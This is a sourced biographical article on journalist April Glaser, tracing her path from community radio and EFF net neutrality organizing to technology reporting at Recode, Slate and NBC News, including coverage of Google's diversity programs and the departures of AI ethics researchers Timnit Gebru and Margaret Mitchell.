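# April Glaser: From Digital Rights Advocacy to Technology Reporting at NBC News

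## Community radio, net neutrality and the Electronic Frontier Foundation

April Glaser is an American journalist who has covered the technology industry and its workers for Wired, Recode, Slate and NBC News. She was an activist before she became a reporter. As a teenager in Nashville, she helped put a community radio station on the air. She then organized for the Prometheus Radio Project, a Philadelphia nonprofit that builds such stations, and for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US nonprofit founded in 1990 that litigates and campaigns for digital rights such as privacy and free expression online. Her reporting covered subjects including robots, AI and Google's handling of employees' discrimination complaints. In 2021 she began a fellowship at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics.

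The dates of these jobs come from scattered notices, and several are only outer limits:

- Prometheus Radio Project: from some time after April 2005; end date uncertain
- EFF: from fall 2013 to some time between November 2014 and September 2016
- Wired: a fellowship that ended by September 2016; start date uncertain
- Recode: from 19 September 2016; end date uncertain
- Slate: by December 2017; start and end dates uncertain
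- NBC News: until 2021; start date uncertain
- Shorenstein Center: from the 2021–22 academic year; end date uncertain

The dates of Glaser's work at Prometheus are the hardest to establish. Rowland (2014), in *April Glaser talks about civil liberties in the digital world*, places it before her studies at Temple University, where she graduated in 2012, but also credits her with helping to pass a 2010 law. Wave Farm's *April Glaser* (2008) already describes a philosophy student who had gone to Philadelphia to work for Prometheus. Either she kept working there while she studied, or the credit is for work she did some years before the law passed. For her later jobs, Roush (2016), in *Recode hires Glaser to cover robots and drones*, gives her start date at Recode and mentions her Wired fellowship. Slate's *Recently in Net Neutrality* shows her byline in December 2017.

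### Low-power radio

Community radio stations are local, noncommercial stations run by residents or nonprofits. In the US, they often use low-power FM licences, which allow a signal of up to 100 watts. The movement for these licences grew out of anger at large station owners. In 1996 Congress removed the national limit on how many radio stations one company could hold, and in that year alone the 50 largest chains grew from 876 stations to 1,187, Nashville Scene reported. Meanwhile, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US broadcasters, was shutting down small unlicensed "pirate" stations. Some of the pirates hired lawyers and began to petition for a legal way to broadcast.

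The Prometheus Radio Project came out of that fight in 1998. It describes its work as building stations, supporting the groups that run them and helping the public take part in decisions about the media. WHYY's *Prometheus — and other small radio stations — unbound* found about six people working in a church basement in West Philadelphia. The group's best-known method was the "barn-raising", in which volunteers from around the country met for a few days and built a station together.

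Its main cause in Congress was the Local Community Radio Act. FM channels in the US are 0.2 megahertz apart. When the FCC created low-power licences in 2000, it planned to let a small station broadcast three channels away from a large one. Commercial broadcasters warned of interference, and Congress ordered the agency to keep that third channel clear as well, which ruled out nearly every frequency in the big cities, where the dial was crowded. The Act, which Congress passed in December 2010 and President Obama signed the next month, removed the restriction. A large station at 98.9, for example, no longer automatically blocks a small one at 98.3 or 99.5. About 794 low-power stations were on the air by 2013, according to Macmillan's *Alternative Voices*, and the FCC accepted a new round of applications under the looser rule that year.

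Glaser's part in this is clearest in Nashville, where a local reporter was present. A small group had been meeting since 1997 to plan a station called Radio Free Nashville. The FCC gave it a tentative permit in 2002, but a rival station's objection delayed the project for sixteen months, and the group had until 30 April 2005 to get on the air or lose the permit. With eight months left it had no site, because the man who had offered space on his radio tower had died. Glaser, then 17, had been coming to the monthly meetings and told her family about the problem. The family moved to Pasquo, outside the city, and bought a mobile home that doubled as the station's headquarters. Prometheus called in volunteers, as Democracy Now!'s *Radio Free Nashville Set to Launch Station* (2005) also reported, and more than 90 people raised the 75-foot tower by hand because no crane could reach the property.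 Glaser was in the studio ordering technicians to watch where they stepped ten minutes before the station signed on at 7 p.m. on 3 April.

Later biographies give Glaser different titles for this work. Personal Democracy Forum's *April Glaser*, a speaker's note from her time at Slate, calls her the station's founder. The Shorenstein Center's *Technology and Social Change Project Announces 2021-2022 Fellows* and Just Tech's *April Glaser* both call her a co-founder. Those two share most of their wording, and such notes usually come from their subject or an employer, so they hardly count as two independent sources. Nashville Scene names three founders, Beau Hunter and the siblings Ginny and Greg Welsch, who began meeting when Glaser was about nine. "Founder" therefore overstates her role, but "co-founder" is defensible if it includes the people without whom the station would have missed its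 deadline.

The evidence for her work at Prometheus itself is thinner. Personal Democracy Forum says she helped build stations and organized public participation in FCC hearings around the country on media ownership. Rowland adds that she testified before the FCC several times. Both accounts probably rest on her own, though they are consistent with the Wave Farm note, which was written during the campaign. She was one of several people who worked on the radio bill. Chynoweth, another Prometheus organizer, published appeals to readers to press their legislators. The Act relaxed one spacing rule, and would-be stations still had to find a free frequency and apply for it, so the speaker's note is wrong to claim that the Act reallocated all unused FM spectrum to local communities.

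### The net neutrality fight of 2014

Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers must not block, slow or favour particular lawful traffic. In the standard example, from 2007, customers of the cable company Comcast found that their transfers over BitTorrent, a system for passing large files directly between users, kept breaking off. Comcast's equipment was sending each of the two computers a forged message that appeared to come from the other and told it to end the connection. McSherry, Tien and colleagues (2014) reminded the FCC in *Reply Comments Regarding Proposed Rulemaking* that Comcast had denied interfering until outside tests proved that it had. EFF's *In Defense of a Neutral Net* (2025) still lists forged messages first among providers' abuses.

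The FCC had trouble forbidding such things because in 2002 it had classified cable internet access as an "information service" rather than a "telecommunications service" like the telephone. Operators of telecommunications services must carry everyone's traffic without unreasonable discrimination. The FCC issued neutrality rules anyway in 2010, and Verizon sued. In January 2014 a federal appeals court threw out the core of the rules, ruling that the agency could not impose telephone-style duties on companies it had chosen not to treat like telephone companies.

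Glaser responded to the ruling within days in an EFF post, which Gizmodo republished under her name as *Why the FCC Can't Actually Save Net Neutrality* and Common Dreams (2014) also carried. She supported net neutrality but had doubts about the FCC as its enforcer. The agency had claimed "ancillary" authority, a power Congress had never spelled out, and she warned that if the courts accepted the claim, a later commission could use the same power for worse ends. The 2010 rules also had loopholes, including exceptions for "reasonable efforts" against copyright infringement and for requests from law enforcement. In an argument that resembles Prometheus's, Glaser wrote that the FCC was supposed to regulate radio and television in the public interest but had let a few companies buy up the stations, which gutted newsrooms and left fewer local voices. She preferred more competition among providers,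 and suggested a law from Congress or a right for subscribers to sue, though she admitted that the companies would fight both.

Free Press, a media reform group and an ally of EFF, objected in a piece that Common Dreams (2014) carried in early February. It said Glaser's post never mentioned the obvious remedy, which was for the FCC to reclassify broadband as a telecommunications service. Free Press argued that the agency had lost because it relied on the wrong legal theory, when the right one was already in the statute. It added that reclassification would also address EFF's worry about overreach, since the FCC could regulate the networks but not what travels over them. Subscribers would even gain the right to challenge their providers, as Glaser had asked.

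Free Press had the stronger legal argument in this exchange, and EFF later adopted its position. In July 2014 Glaser signed an issue of EFF's newsletter, EFFector, that called on the FCC to reclassify, because otherwise it would lack the authority to stop providers from slowing sites that could not pay. She did not mention the January post. She still distrusted the agency, and also demanded "forbearance", a formal commitment by the FCC not to apply the rest of the old telephone rules to the internet. She recalled that in the early 2000s the commission had ignored hundreds of thousands of people who wrote in to oppose media consolidation. It is impossible to tell how much of the change in position was her own, since she wrote both pieces as "we", speaking for EFF.

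By September she was the last of five people named on EFF's formal reply to the providers. McSherry and colleagues again asked for reclassification with forbearance. They also wanted an easy route to exemptions for small providers and a fresh look at "open access", an old rule that had fostered competition between internet services. Much of the filing concerns disclosure. They wanted providers to report congestion, preferably as it happens, because a customer whose video stalls cannot tell whether the cause is the website, a network in between or a provider that refuses to enlarge a crowded connection. They answered the objection that reclassification would discourage investment with figures from Free Press, which showed that telecom carriers had invested 55 percent more a year when the stricter rules applied to them. That is weak evidence, since those years include the telecom boom of the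 late 1990s.

Glaser's June 2014 post on EFF's site about what cities could do without Washington sounds the most like a community organizer's. Boing Boing (2014) credits it to Glaser and Corynne McSherry, EFF's intellectual property director. They wrote that San Francisco had more than 110 miles of fiber-optic cable under its streets and used only a fraction of it. Chattanooga's public electric utility was offering residents internet service at a gigabit per second, about a hundred times the average US speed. Twenty states had laws that restricted or discouraged cities from offering their own service. Glaser and McSherry granted that public networks would not solve every problem, but argued that customers with a second provider available can leave one that discriminates.

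In 2014 Glaser set out to protect internet users, small businesses and independent media from the handful of companies that controlled the lines. She was already concerned with who holds power over a technology, but workers hardly figure in this early work. Her interest in the employees of technology companies came later, and there is no sign of it in her EFF posts.

The FCC voted for reclassification in February 2015. It repealed the rules in December 2017 and restored them in April 2024, but the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals struck them down in January 2025. No federal net neutrality rule is now in force, though California and some other states have their own laws.

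### What the organizing consisted of

Before the FCC can make a rule, it has to publish a proposal and invite written comments from the public. An organizer's job in such a campaign is mostly to get people to respond to a document they would never otherwise read. EFF built a website for this, DearFCC.org, and Glaser's newsletter and the post about cities both end by directing readers to it. By mid-September 2014 the FCC had received over 1.7 million comments, and EFF counted more than 127,000 of them, about 7 percent, as sent through its tool. The newsletter also carried an urgent request for readers to phone their representatives within a day or two, because members of the House were trying to amend a spending bill to strip the FCC of the power to reclassify.

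In August 2014, EFF and dozens of other groups invited the five FCC commissioners to the San Francisco Bay Area to hear from the public. The commissioners did not come, so the groups held the hearing without them at San Francisco City Hall on 20 November. EFF promised in its announcement to collect testimony for the public record. Before the hearing, supporters rallied outside in the rain with a giant puppet of a telecom executive. Inside, according to EFF's report, librarians, musicians, city officials, the head of a small internet provider and former FCC commissioner Michael Copps spoke to a packed room. A press release circulated on the mailing list of Sudo Room (2014), an Oakland hackerspace, quotes Glaser as EFF's activist. President Obama had endorsed reclassification ten days before the hearing, but she warned that the FCC might still settle for a "half-baked plan". Glaser had learned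 from her work on media ownership to bring local people to testify and make it awkward for the agency to ignore them, and the hearing used the same method.

The biographies also differ on whether she led this effort. The Shorenstein Center says she led EFF's grassroots outreach and strategy in the campaign, while Personal Democracy Forum calls her one of the key organizers of the national campaign. These could both be true, since the first concerns one organization and the second the whole movement. Documents from the time show that she worked on the campaign but do not establish how senior she was. Common Dreams' *April Glaser*, a note from her EFF years, calls her a staff activist who focused on community outreach, and she signed the July newsletter as a member of the activism team. No independent account says that she led EFF's outreach, though the claim is believable given her job. The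 claim that she was a key national organizer calls for more caution. Waging Nonviolence's *Open Internet advocates prepare for new battle over net neutrality* does not mention her, and it describes a movement with many centres, including a coalition of over a hundred organizations that the Center for Media Justice put together and a large online drive by the group Fight for the Future.

Besides working on net neutrality, Glaser devoted much of her public speaking at EFF to the National Security Agency's mass surveillance, which Edward Snowden had exposed in the summer of 2013, a few months before she joined. In April 2014 she lectured at Wesleyan University on two lawsuits EFF had brought against the agency. That spring EFF staff toured campuses from Oregon to Massachusetts. More than 250 people came to an event at Iowa State University, where administrators had earlier resisted a student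 group that wanted to discuss online anonymity tools.

The same concern drew Glaser to libraries. Alison Macrina, a librarian in Watertown, Massachusetts, had begun teaching privacy classes and installing protective software on the library's public computers. In September 2014, Macrina (2014), writing with Glaser on the website Boing Boing, argued that libraries need not fully participate in tracking their patrons and can give them a way to opt out. At the end of that year, Macrina won a Knight Foundation grant to take the training across the country, and the Library Freedom Project began. Boing Boing's byline page shows that the two wrote together again in June 2015 to announce a workshop for librarians and hackers in San Francisco. According to Glaser's speaker's note, she helped found the project. The Library Freedom Project's own history describes Macrina as the founder and two staff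 members of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts as the first partners. It lists Glaser among the people at EFF and elsewhere Macrina made contact with as the work spread, so "early collaborator" would be a safer description of Glaser than "co-founder".

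## Reporting on robots, AI and online platforms at Wired, Recode and Slate

Glaser moved from EFF into journalism through an editorial fellowship at Wired, according to Next TV's *Glaser Joins NBC News' Tech Investigative Team*. Recode, a technology news site, then hired her in September 2016 to cover robots, drones and smart machines, a beat that she told Roush "truly fascinated" her. She still did some community work as a board member of an Oakland hackerspace, a shared workshop for programmers and tinkerers.

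Two Recode stories from 2017, both about delivery robot laws, illustrate this beat. In March, Virginia became the first US state to let delivery robots use sidewalks and crosswalks. The robots could weigh up to 50 pounds and had to stay under 10 miles per hour. Someone had to supervise them remotely but, unlike with aerial drones, did not have to keep them in sight. According to TechSpot's summary of Recode's report, Starship Technologies, which makes such robots, had helped draft the law. In June, Wisconsin passed a similar law with an 80-pound limit, and Fortune (2017) credited Recode with reporting that Starship had helped introduce that bill too.

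Neither summary names Recode's reporter, but both stories fit Glaser's assignment. Recode reported the terms of the laws and interviewed Ron Villanueva, one of the Virginia sponsors, which gives good evidence of what the states allowed and whom they had consulted. That would have interested anyone who had spent 2014 arguing about how much influence internet providers had over their regulator. Neither summary mentions the couriers whose work the robots might do.

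### Slate and "If Then"

By December 2017 Glaser was at Slate, an online magazine that gives its writers more room to argue. Next TV lists her subjects there as labor and workplace culture, online hate groups and tech policy. She also hosted a weekly podcast, "If Then", with her colleague Will Oremus. In the launch trailer, Slate promised a show about "technology, society, and power", with examples including algorithms that take people's jobs and Uber drivers who want benefits. Work was therefore at least one of her many topics before the Google protests of 2018.

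In Slate's early 2018 episode *FISA and Fury*, the hosts discussed a new lobbying group that former Facebook and Google employees had set up to campaign against the industry. They also recommended a New York Times article on a driver's suicide and the gig economy. That April, in Slate's *Alexa, How Do You Really Work?* (2018), they discussed Sinclair Broadcasting, the largest owner of US television stations, which had made its local news anchors read a script from head office. Glaser had warned about this kind of thing when she campaigned against media consolidation. In the same episode, Oremus interviewed the Amazon executive in charge of the Alexa voice assistant's software, who thought users' worries about privacy were misplaced.

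After Oremus left the show, he returned for an episode on why technology journalism had become so much more critical. According to the episode description, which MacSurfer carried, the job had once been "all about marveling at the new," but writers were now holding power to account. Glaser moved from covering robots to covering hate groups and workers while much of the press was turning against the industry, so her activist past cannot fully explain the change.

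### Hate groups on Discord and Telegram

Discord is a chat service built for gamers, and its users set up their own groups, called servers. White nationalists used it to organize the "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017, where a driver rammed a group of protesters, killing a woman. Two days later Discord shut down a far-right server and promised to keep acting against "all forms of hate".

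In 2018 Glaser reported in Slate that white supremacists still had a safe space on Discord. GamesIndustry.biz compared her report with the company's promise and concluded that it had not followed through. Discord later made a concerted effort to remove its worst groups, according to InsideHook's *How Discord Saved Itself From the Alt-Right*. Her article was one of several on the problem, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to her.

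A year later, after the mass shooting in El Paso in early August 2019, Slate reported that Telegram, a messaging app known for its privacy features, had filled with hate speech and posts about the gunman's manifesto. News Literacy Matters, which cites that report, explains that Telegram attracted white nationalists banned from Facebook and Twitter because they could post there anonymously. Pro-democracy activists were moving to the app for much the same reason.

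This subject was awkward for Glaser, who had promoted privacy tools at EFF. She does not seem to have concluded that more monitoring was the answer, since her 28 August headline was "Social Media Surveillance Alone Won't Prevent Hate-Fueled Mass Shootings".

### Advocacy, reporting and opinion

Glaser has worked as an advocate, a reporter and a columnist. Just Tech calls her a "journalist and columnist" for her years at Slate, Recode and Wired. An advocate speaks for a cause or an organization and asks people to act, while a columnist argues for a view under their own name. A reporter has to establish facts with evidence that others can check, including facts that are inconvenient for the reporter's own side.

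Her January 2014 post on net neutrality was advocacy even when Gizmodo ran it under her byline, because she was speaking for EFF. The Discord story was reporting, though it also made a clear judgment. Slate's index of her articles, *Recently by April Glaser*, includes both news and opinion from the summer of 2019. On 31 July she reported that the bank Capital One had taken nearly two weeks to disclose that it had been hacked. A week earlier she had given her opinion of a policy decision, telling readers not to be "too impressed" with the $5 billion fine the Federal Trade Commission had imposed on Facebook.

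The hardest case is Glaser's essay about John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of her former employer, EFF. Barlow, who also wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead, told the world's governments in his 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" that they had no authority online. Slate published *The Incomplete Vision of John Perry Barlow* (Glaser, 2018) on 8 February 2018, the day after he died.

Glaser argued that Barlow had taught a generation of activists to defend personal liberty on the internet but had left out justice. She wondered what the internet would be like if its pioneers had cared as much about human rights and open creativity. In her view, it had become "often deleteriously corporatized". The Parallax's *Internet freedom bard John Perry Barlow missed a big threat*, a sympathetic account, gives her main reasons: Barlow's libertarian politics made him hostile to regulation, and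 he was close to the heads of Silicon Valley companies, so he overlooked the threat from corporations while watching the government. Glaser acknowledged that starting EFF showed he understood the need to work with government.

Mike Godwin, EFF's first employee, wrote the best reply, R Street's *Cyberspace has always been about more than just freedom*. He pointed out that Barlow was one of three founders. Mitch Kapor, who paid for most of EFF's early work, was a progressive Democrat. The organization opened a Washington office in 1991 and pushed for public and private investment in the network. Its first newsletters criticised Prodigy, an early online service, for restricting what customers could say, and warned against relying on "pure" market forces to keep communications open. Godwin read the Declaration as a response to one law, the 1996 telecommunications act, which would have criminalised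 a great deal of online speech. EFF concentrated on governments because they posed the first threats.

Godwin also defended the legal protection that EFF wanted for platforms. In 1991 a court had compared an online service to a bookstore, which is not normally liable for the contents of its books. A later ruling seemed to make services liable if they moderated at all. Section 230 of the 1996 act fixed this by letting companies remove material without becoming responsible for everything they left up. Godwin thought this served justice as well as liberty, because a company that fears lawsuits will silence unpopular and marginal users first.

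Godwin has the stronger argument about the history. EFF did concern itself with companies, and Glaser's own campaign there in 2014 is a later example. One manifesto also seems unlikely to have determined how the internet developed. But the early efforts he describes were mostly about access, speech and privacy. They included persuading companies to behave well and shielding them from lawsuits, neither of which would have stopped a platform from becoming dominant. He came close to conceding this in R Street's *Did the Early Internet Activists Blow It?* in 2020. He again disputed Glaser's account of EFF, but wrote that he and his colleagues "clearly got wrong" how far large platforms would dominate their markets, and should have foreseen it.

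The Barlow essay is an opinion piece in which Glaser argued a contestable view. Godwin, an EFF veteran, objects to her account of the history of the organization, for which she used to speak. He refers to "Glaser and other activists" but never suggests that her background disqualified her from writing the essay.

### The Indymedia essay

Glaser returned to Barlow eighteen months later in the magazine Logic. *Another Network is Possible* (Glaser, 2019) describes Indymedia, a network of activist news sites that began at the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. Its website had 1.5 million visitors in its first week, and by 2004 there were more than 150 local centers in some fifty countries. Anyone could post, years before social media made that common. Glaser traced the idea to Subcomandante Marcos of Mexico's Zapatista rebels, who called for an "intercontinental network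 of alternative communication" in 1996, the year of Barlow's Declaration. Indymedia was her example of the different vision she had found missing in Barlow.

Glaser also explained why Indymedia failed. Its sites were so independent of one another that they struggled to raise money or train leaders. In 2002 the Argentine center objected to a Ford Foundation grant over the foundation's suspected ties to the CIA. Volunteers burned out, and those who could afford to work unpaid tended to be privileged. The US sites began to decline in about 2008. Indymedia had good values but failed for lack of money and organization, which weakens the Barlow essay's suggestion that better values at the start would have produced a better internet.

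Glaser was writing about her own past. As a young activist, she had posted on the Tennessee site about deaths after cuts to state health care and about pollution from coal mining, because the local press ignored such subjects or left out the people affected. "We were reporting with an agenda," she wrote. Activists called this "tactical media", meaning media made to support a political project. She contrasted it with "some imaginary idea of pure journalism".

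That phrase describes Indymedia and is little evidence of how she worked at Slate, though a critic could take it as an admission that she never believed in neutral reporting. She based the essay on interviews with veterans of the network, including one she identified as a former EFF colleague. She concluded as an advocate, urging social movements to build and own their online infrastructure.

### The Google protests and the turn to workers

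While Glaser was at Slate, Google employees were organizing on a scale that was new for the industry. The first big dispute was over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to interpret video and could help target drone strikes. By April 2018, thousands of employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a protest letter, according to the New York Times report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a companywide meeting.

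Dozens of people then resigned. They objected to the use of algorithms in potentially lethal work, and Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* also lists the complaint that executives had become less open and paid less attention to workers' objections. In June, Google said it would not seek another Maven contract. Tarnoff, who interviewed one of the organizers for the socialist magazine Jacobin, put the number of signatures by then at nearly five thousand and called the result a victory for the workers.

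The second dispute was about how Google treated its staff. In late October 2018, employees learned that the board had approved a $90 million payout to Andy Rubin, a former executive, even though it had found a subordinate's sexual misconduct claims against him credible. The Los Angeles Times' *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists* (2019) recounts that Claire Stapleton, who worked at YouTube, suggested on an internal mailing list for women that they do something about it. Kowitt's *Inside Google's Civil War* (2019) reports that the walkout began on 1 November, when about 100 people left the Tokyo office, and that thirteen hours later the elevators in New York were so full that employees took the stairs. More than 20,000 employees took part, according to Segarra's *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy* (2018).

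These protests linked the question of what a company's AI is for with the question of how much say its employees have, which people had usually treated separately. It is not clear how closely Glaser covered the protests at the time. In the Logic essay, published nine months after the walkout, she mentioned a related episode from the spring of 2019, when Google dissolved an outside council on AI ethics after an outcry over one member, the head of the conservative Heritage Foundation. She used it to show what an uproar on social media can achieve, and did not mention Google's employees. Engadget's *How Google's scandals gave rise to the tech labor movement* places the same episode in a history of workplace organizing and traces it partly to anger over Maven.

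On 26 August, after Google tightened its rules on what employees could say to one another, Glaser asked in an article what the change meant for people who had joined a famously outspoken office. In passages that ArnoldIT's *Google* (2019) quotes, she wrote that Google had encouraged employees to be "their true, unfiltered selves" on its internal forums, as long as that energy helped the company succeed. She cited an internal memo reminding staff that billions of people rely on Google for trustworthy information. She also compared an office that harms some workers with moderation policies that harm some users. The memo is not evidence that one harm led to the other, and Glaser allowed that they "may be separate problems".

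Labor was still only part of her coverage. Slate's index lists twenty of her articles between 9 July and 3 September 2019. Judging by the headlines, three are about work: the Google article, an interview with an Amazon warehouse worker about the Prime Day sale, and a piece on how food delivery apps handle tips. Four are about extremism or mass shootings, and four are about facial recognition and other surveillance. Only one headline mentions AI, and it concerns users' privacy, specifically whether companies need to "snoop into private conversations" to improve the technology. But when NBC News hired her for its technology investigations team in San Francisco, Next TV listed labor and workplace culture first among the subjects she had covered at Slate.

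## Google's AI ethics dispute and its employees' discrimination complaints

Glaser joined Olivia Solon and Cyrus Farivar at NBC News on a team that had recently won a regional journalism award for its Silicon Valley coverage, according to Next TV. Next TV's report is undated, but she was working there by May 2020. Over the next ten months, NBC published several stories about how Google treated employees who complained of racism and sexism, including Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on the harms of AI.

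### The end of a training program

On 13 May 2020, Glaser reported claims that Google had cut back its diversity programs to avoid seeming hostile to conservatives. The Next Web's *Employees say Google cut diversity programs to make conservatives happy* (2020) names her as the author. According to Silicon Republic's *Staff claim Google cut diversity initiatives over fear of conservative backlash* (2020), the eight sources were all current or former employees who spoke anonymously. Six said Google had outsourced jobs on its diversity teams or left them vacant, and seven said they believed the company wanted to protect itself from a conservative backlash.

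The main example was Sojourn, a multi-session course on implicit racial bias. Outlets date its end differently. The Independent's *Google employees claim company is stopping diversity programmes to appeal to right-wingers* reports that the last session was in 2018 and that the course had closed completely by 2019. Thubron, in *Google denies its diversity programs are shuttering to appease conservatives*, writes that Google confirmed cutting the course in 2018, while Android Central's *Google reportedly cut its diversity programs to avoid being seen as liberal* says the company cut it entirely in 2019. Both dates could be right if Google stopped holding sessions in 2018 and closed the program the next year.

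Google called any suggestion that it had scaled back its diversity work "entirely false". It admitted ending Sojourn, a course about American racism, but said the course was too hard to extend to its offices worldwide. Employees said two other diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) courses, DEI for Managers and Allyship 101, were also gone. Google would not say whether these still existed, only that their ideas had moved into another course for managers.

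The sources could see that a course had ended and that colleagues had moved to other work, but they were less able to know why. Seven people from different teams agreed about the motive, but they could all have been mistaken, and none of the outlets that summarised the report mentions a memo or an executive who confirmed it.

Still, the motive was plausible. One source said Google feared lawsuits from "right-wing white employees", and it had just been through one. In 2017 it fired James Damore, an engineer whose memo argued that biology helps explain why few women work in technology. He sued for discrimination against white conservative men. A week before Glaser's report, he asked the court to dismiss the case. Google's own explanation is not very convincing because, as Glaser pointed out, most of its employees were in the US. Both motives may have played a part.

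Less than two weeks after the report, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Google then reversed course, and chief executive Sundar Pichai set a goal of raising the representation of underrepresented groups in the company's leadership by 30 percent by 2025, according to *Google scraps diversity hiring goals* (Liedtke, 2025).

### Gebru's paper and the two departures

AI ethics is research and debate about the harms of AI systems, such as bias, and about who is responsible for them. Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, was known for her work on discrimination by AI systems and had co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that supports Black researchers in the field.

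In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. They called the models "stochastic parrots" because, in their view, they imitate the statistical patterns of language without understanding it. They also warned about the energy the models use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. The subject was sensitive because these models were already central to Google's business.

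Gebru gave her account of the dispute to MIT Technology Review that December. A week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, told the team to retract the paper. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply to the criticism she had been able to gather, and asked for a conversation "rather than just further orders". The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or removed the authors' names. Gebru also wrote to an internal mailing list that Google gave managers no incentive to hire more women and had retaliated when she complained. By 2 December she no longer worked at Google.

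Gebru says that Google fired her and cut off her account, and that she learned of it from her own staff. Google says she resigned. She had told managers that she would leave at a later date if they did not meet certain conditions, and Google treated this as a resignation with immediate effect.

Google and Gebru also disagree about the paper. According to Fortune (2020) and Gebru, Google objected that it omitted some relevant research and included too little about how to reduce the problems it raised. Gebru replied that it had 128 citations and that its authors had sought comments from people who build language models and from likely critics. Reviewers often complain of missing literature, but they usually ask for revisions. Gebru says she asked what to add or remove and got no answer. If she is right, the objections do not explain why Google demanded a retraction.

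By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition calling her dismissal "unprecedented research censorship". The next day, *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) reported that a group of Google's AI researchers had demanded changes in policy and leadership, including Kacholia's removal from their chain of command.

Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. Kahn (2021) reports in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that Mitchell said Google had locked her out of its network five weeks earlier, after she used automated software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google said a review had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell acknowledged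 the search, so Google's grounds had at least some factual basis. But the search was also an attempt to document discrimination, and when Google suspended her access, the Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, said it was concerned about retaliation.

On the day Google fired Mitchell, it told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit, but it did not publish the findings. It also announced that it would tie executives' pay to diversity efforts. Its head of research acknowledged that the company should have handled the matter "with more sensitivity".

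Other news organizations broke most of these stories. Gebru told Bloomberg that Google had fired her over the internal email, and Bloomberg also reported the researchers' demands. Mitchell announced her firing on Twitter. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* notes that Axios was first to report the end of the inquiry. NBC added to this coverage by reporting Gebru's experience alongside that of employees who did not work in AI research.

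### Complaints answered with medical leave

Google hired April Curley, one of these employees, in 2014 to recruit students from historically Black colleges and universities, and fired her in September 2020. She announced the firing in a Twitter thread that December, less than three weeks after Gebru's exit. She wrote that Google had screened out applicants from colleges its staff did not recognise, and that a manager had called her Baltimore accent a disability. NBC reported her account, according to The Root's *A Second Top Black Female Employee Reveals She Was Fired From Google*. NBC also spoke to at least one other employee, who said that Black women who "push against the status quo" usually had to leave, according to Newser's *2nd Black Woman at Google Claims Firing*. Neither The Root nor Newser names the NBC reporter, so Glaser's part in this story is uncertain.

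Google had not commented when NBC's story appeared. It later said that it disagreed with Curley's description of her termination but would not discuss her claims because doing so would be inappropriate, according to Vice's *Google Has Shattered Its Pipeline to Black Talent*. Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021) reported that HBCU20x20, an organization that connects students at historically Black colleges and universities with employers, cancelled an agreement to work with Google in response to her posts.

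In March 2021 NBC reported that Google's human resources department had responded to complaints of racism and sexual harassment by suggesting therapy or medical leave. Glaser very probably worked on this story, since she was a guest on KQED's radio program about it, *Google Advised Mental Health Leave to Employees Who Called Out Racism*. TheGrio's *Google employees who filed racism complaints told to seek therapy* (2021) reports that at least ten employees described such treatment. Gizmodo counts Gebru, Curley and nine others, and adds that twelve more current and former employees told NBC the practice was common.

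Benjamin Cruz, an instructional designer at Google Cloud, told human resources in 2019 that a colleague had said their skin was darker than she expected. IT Pro's *Google under fire for 'problematic' response to employee racism complaints* reports that human resources suggested medical leave and then a new role. When Cruz returned from leave, Google turned them down for every position they applied for, and they quit. Claire Stapleton, who had helped organize the 2018 walkout, said human resources recommended mindfulness techniques and medical leave after she complained of a demotion. Gebru said human resources had sent her lists of therapy resources when she raised concerns about the treatment of women, although she already had a therapist.

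Taking leave could also hurt an employee's career, even if human resources meant it to help. Several people returned to a new manager or a different department. Google bases raises and promotions on managers' reviews, and these employees said they missed out because their new managers had not known them long enough to judge their work.

Google told NBC that it investigates all concerns "rigorously", takes firm action against employees who break its rules, and helps people who want to explore a leave of absence. It declined to comment on several individual allegations. Barry Stanton, a British employment lawyer, told IT Pro that asking complainants to take leave was likely to make them feel more victimised, though he thought it could be right to refer someone under severe stress to an assistance program. The claim that Google offered leave instead of an investigation is therefore more damning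 than the suggestion of leave itself. That claim can't be settled without the case files, which are not public.

### From workplace complaints to AI criticism

Readers of these stories may conclude that a company which mishandles its employees' complaints cannot be trusted to listen to its own AI critics. That depends first on whether Google did mishandle complaints, and the March 2021 report is good evidence that it sometimes did. People in different jobs described the same response, some of them gave their names, and twelve others recognised it.

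The reporting is poor evidence of how often this happened. Google had well over 100,000 employees, and those who were satisfied with how it handled their complaints had little reason to contact a reporter. The anonymous sources feared retaliation, which is understandable when retaliation is part of the allegation, but readers cannot tell whether they had other grievances. The named sources are easier to assess, though Gebru, Curley and Stapleton were all in public disputes with the company. A better test would use Google's own records to compare the later careers of people who complained with those of similar colleagues who did not.

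The next inference, from how Google handled complaints to how it handled criticism of its AI, is weaker. Human resources handles complaints about colleagues, while research managers, sometimes with public relations and policy staff, decide what happens to a paper, so one process can work badly even if the other works well. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that some senior leaders in Google Cloud's AI group were "very supportive" and tried to involve the ethics team in their work. Cruz worked in Google Cloud, so the same division seems to have failed an employee who complained of racism while some of its leaders welcomed advice on AI ethics. Google had also declined to seek another Project Maven contract in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, which shows that it could respond to internal critics of its AI work when enough of them objected.

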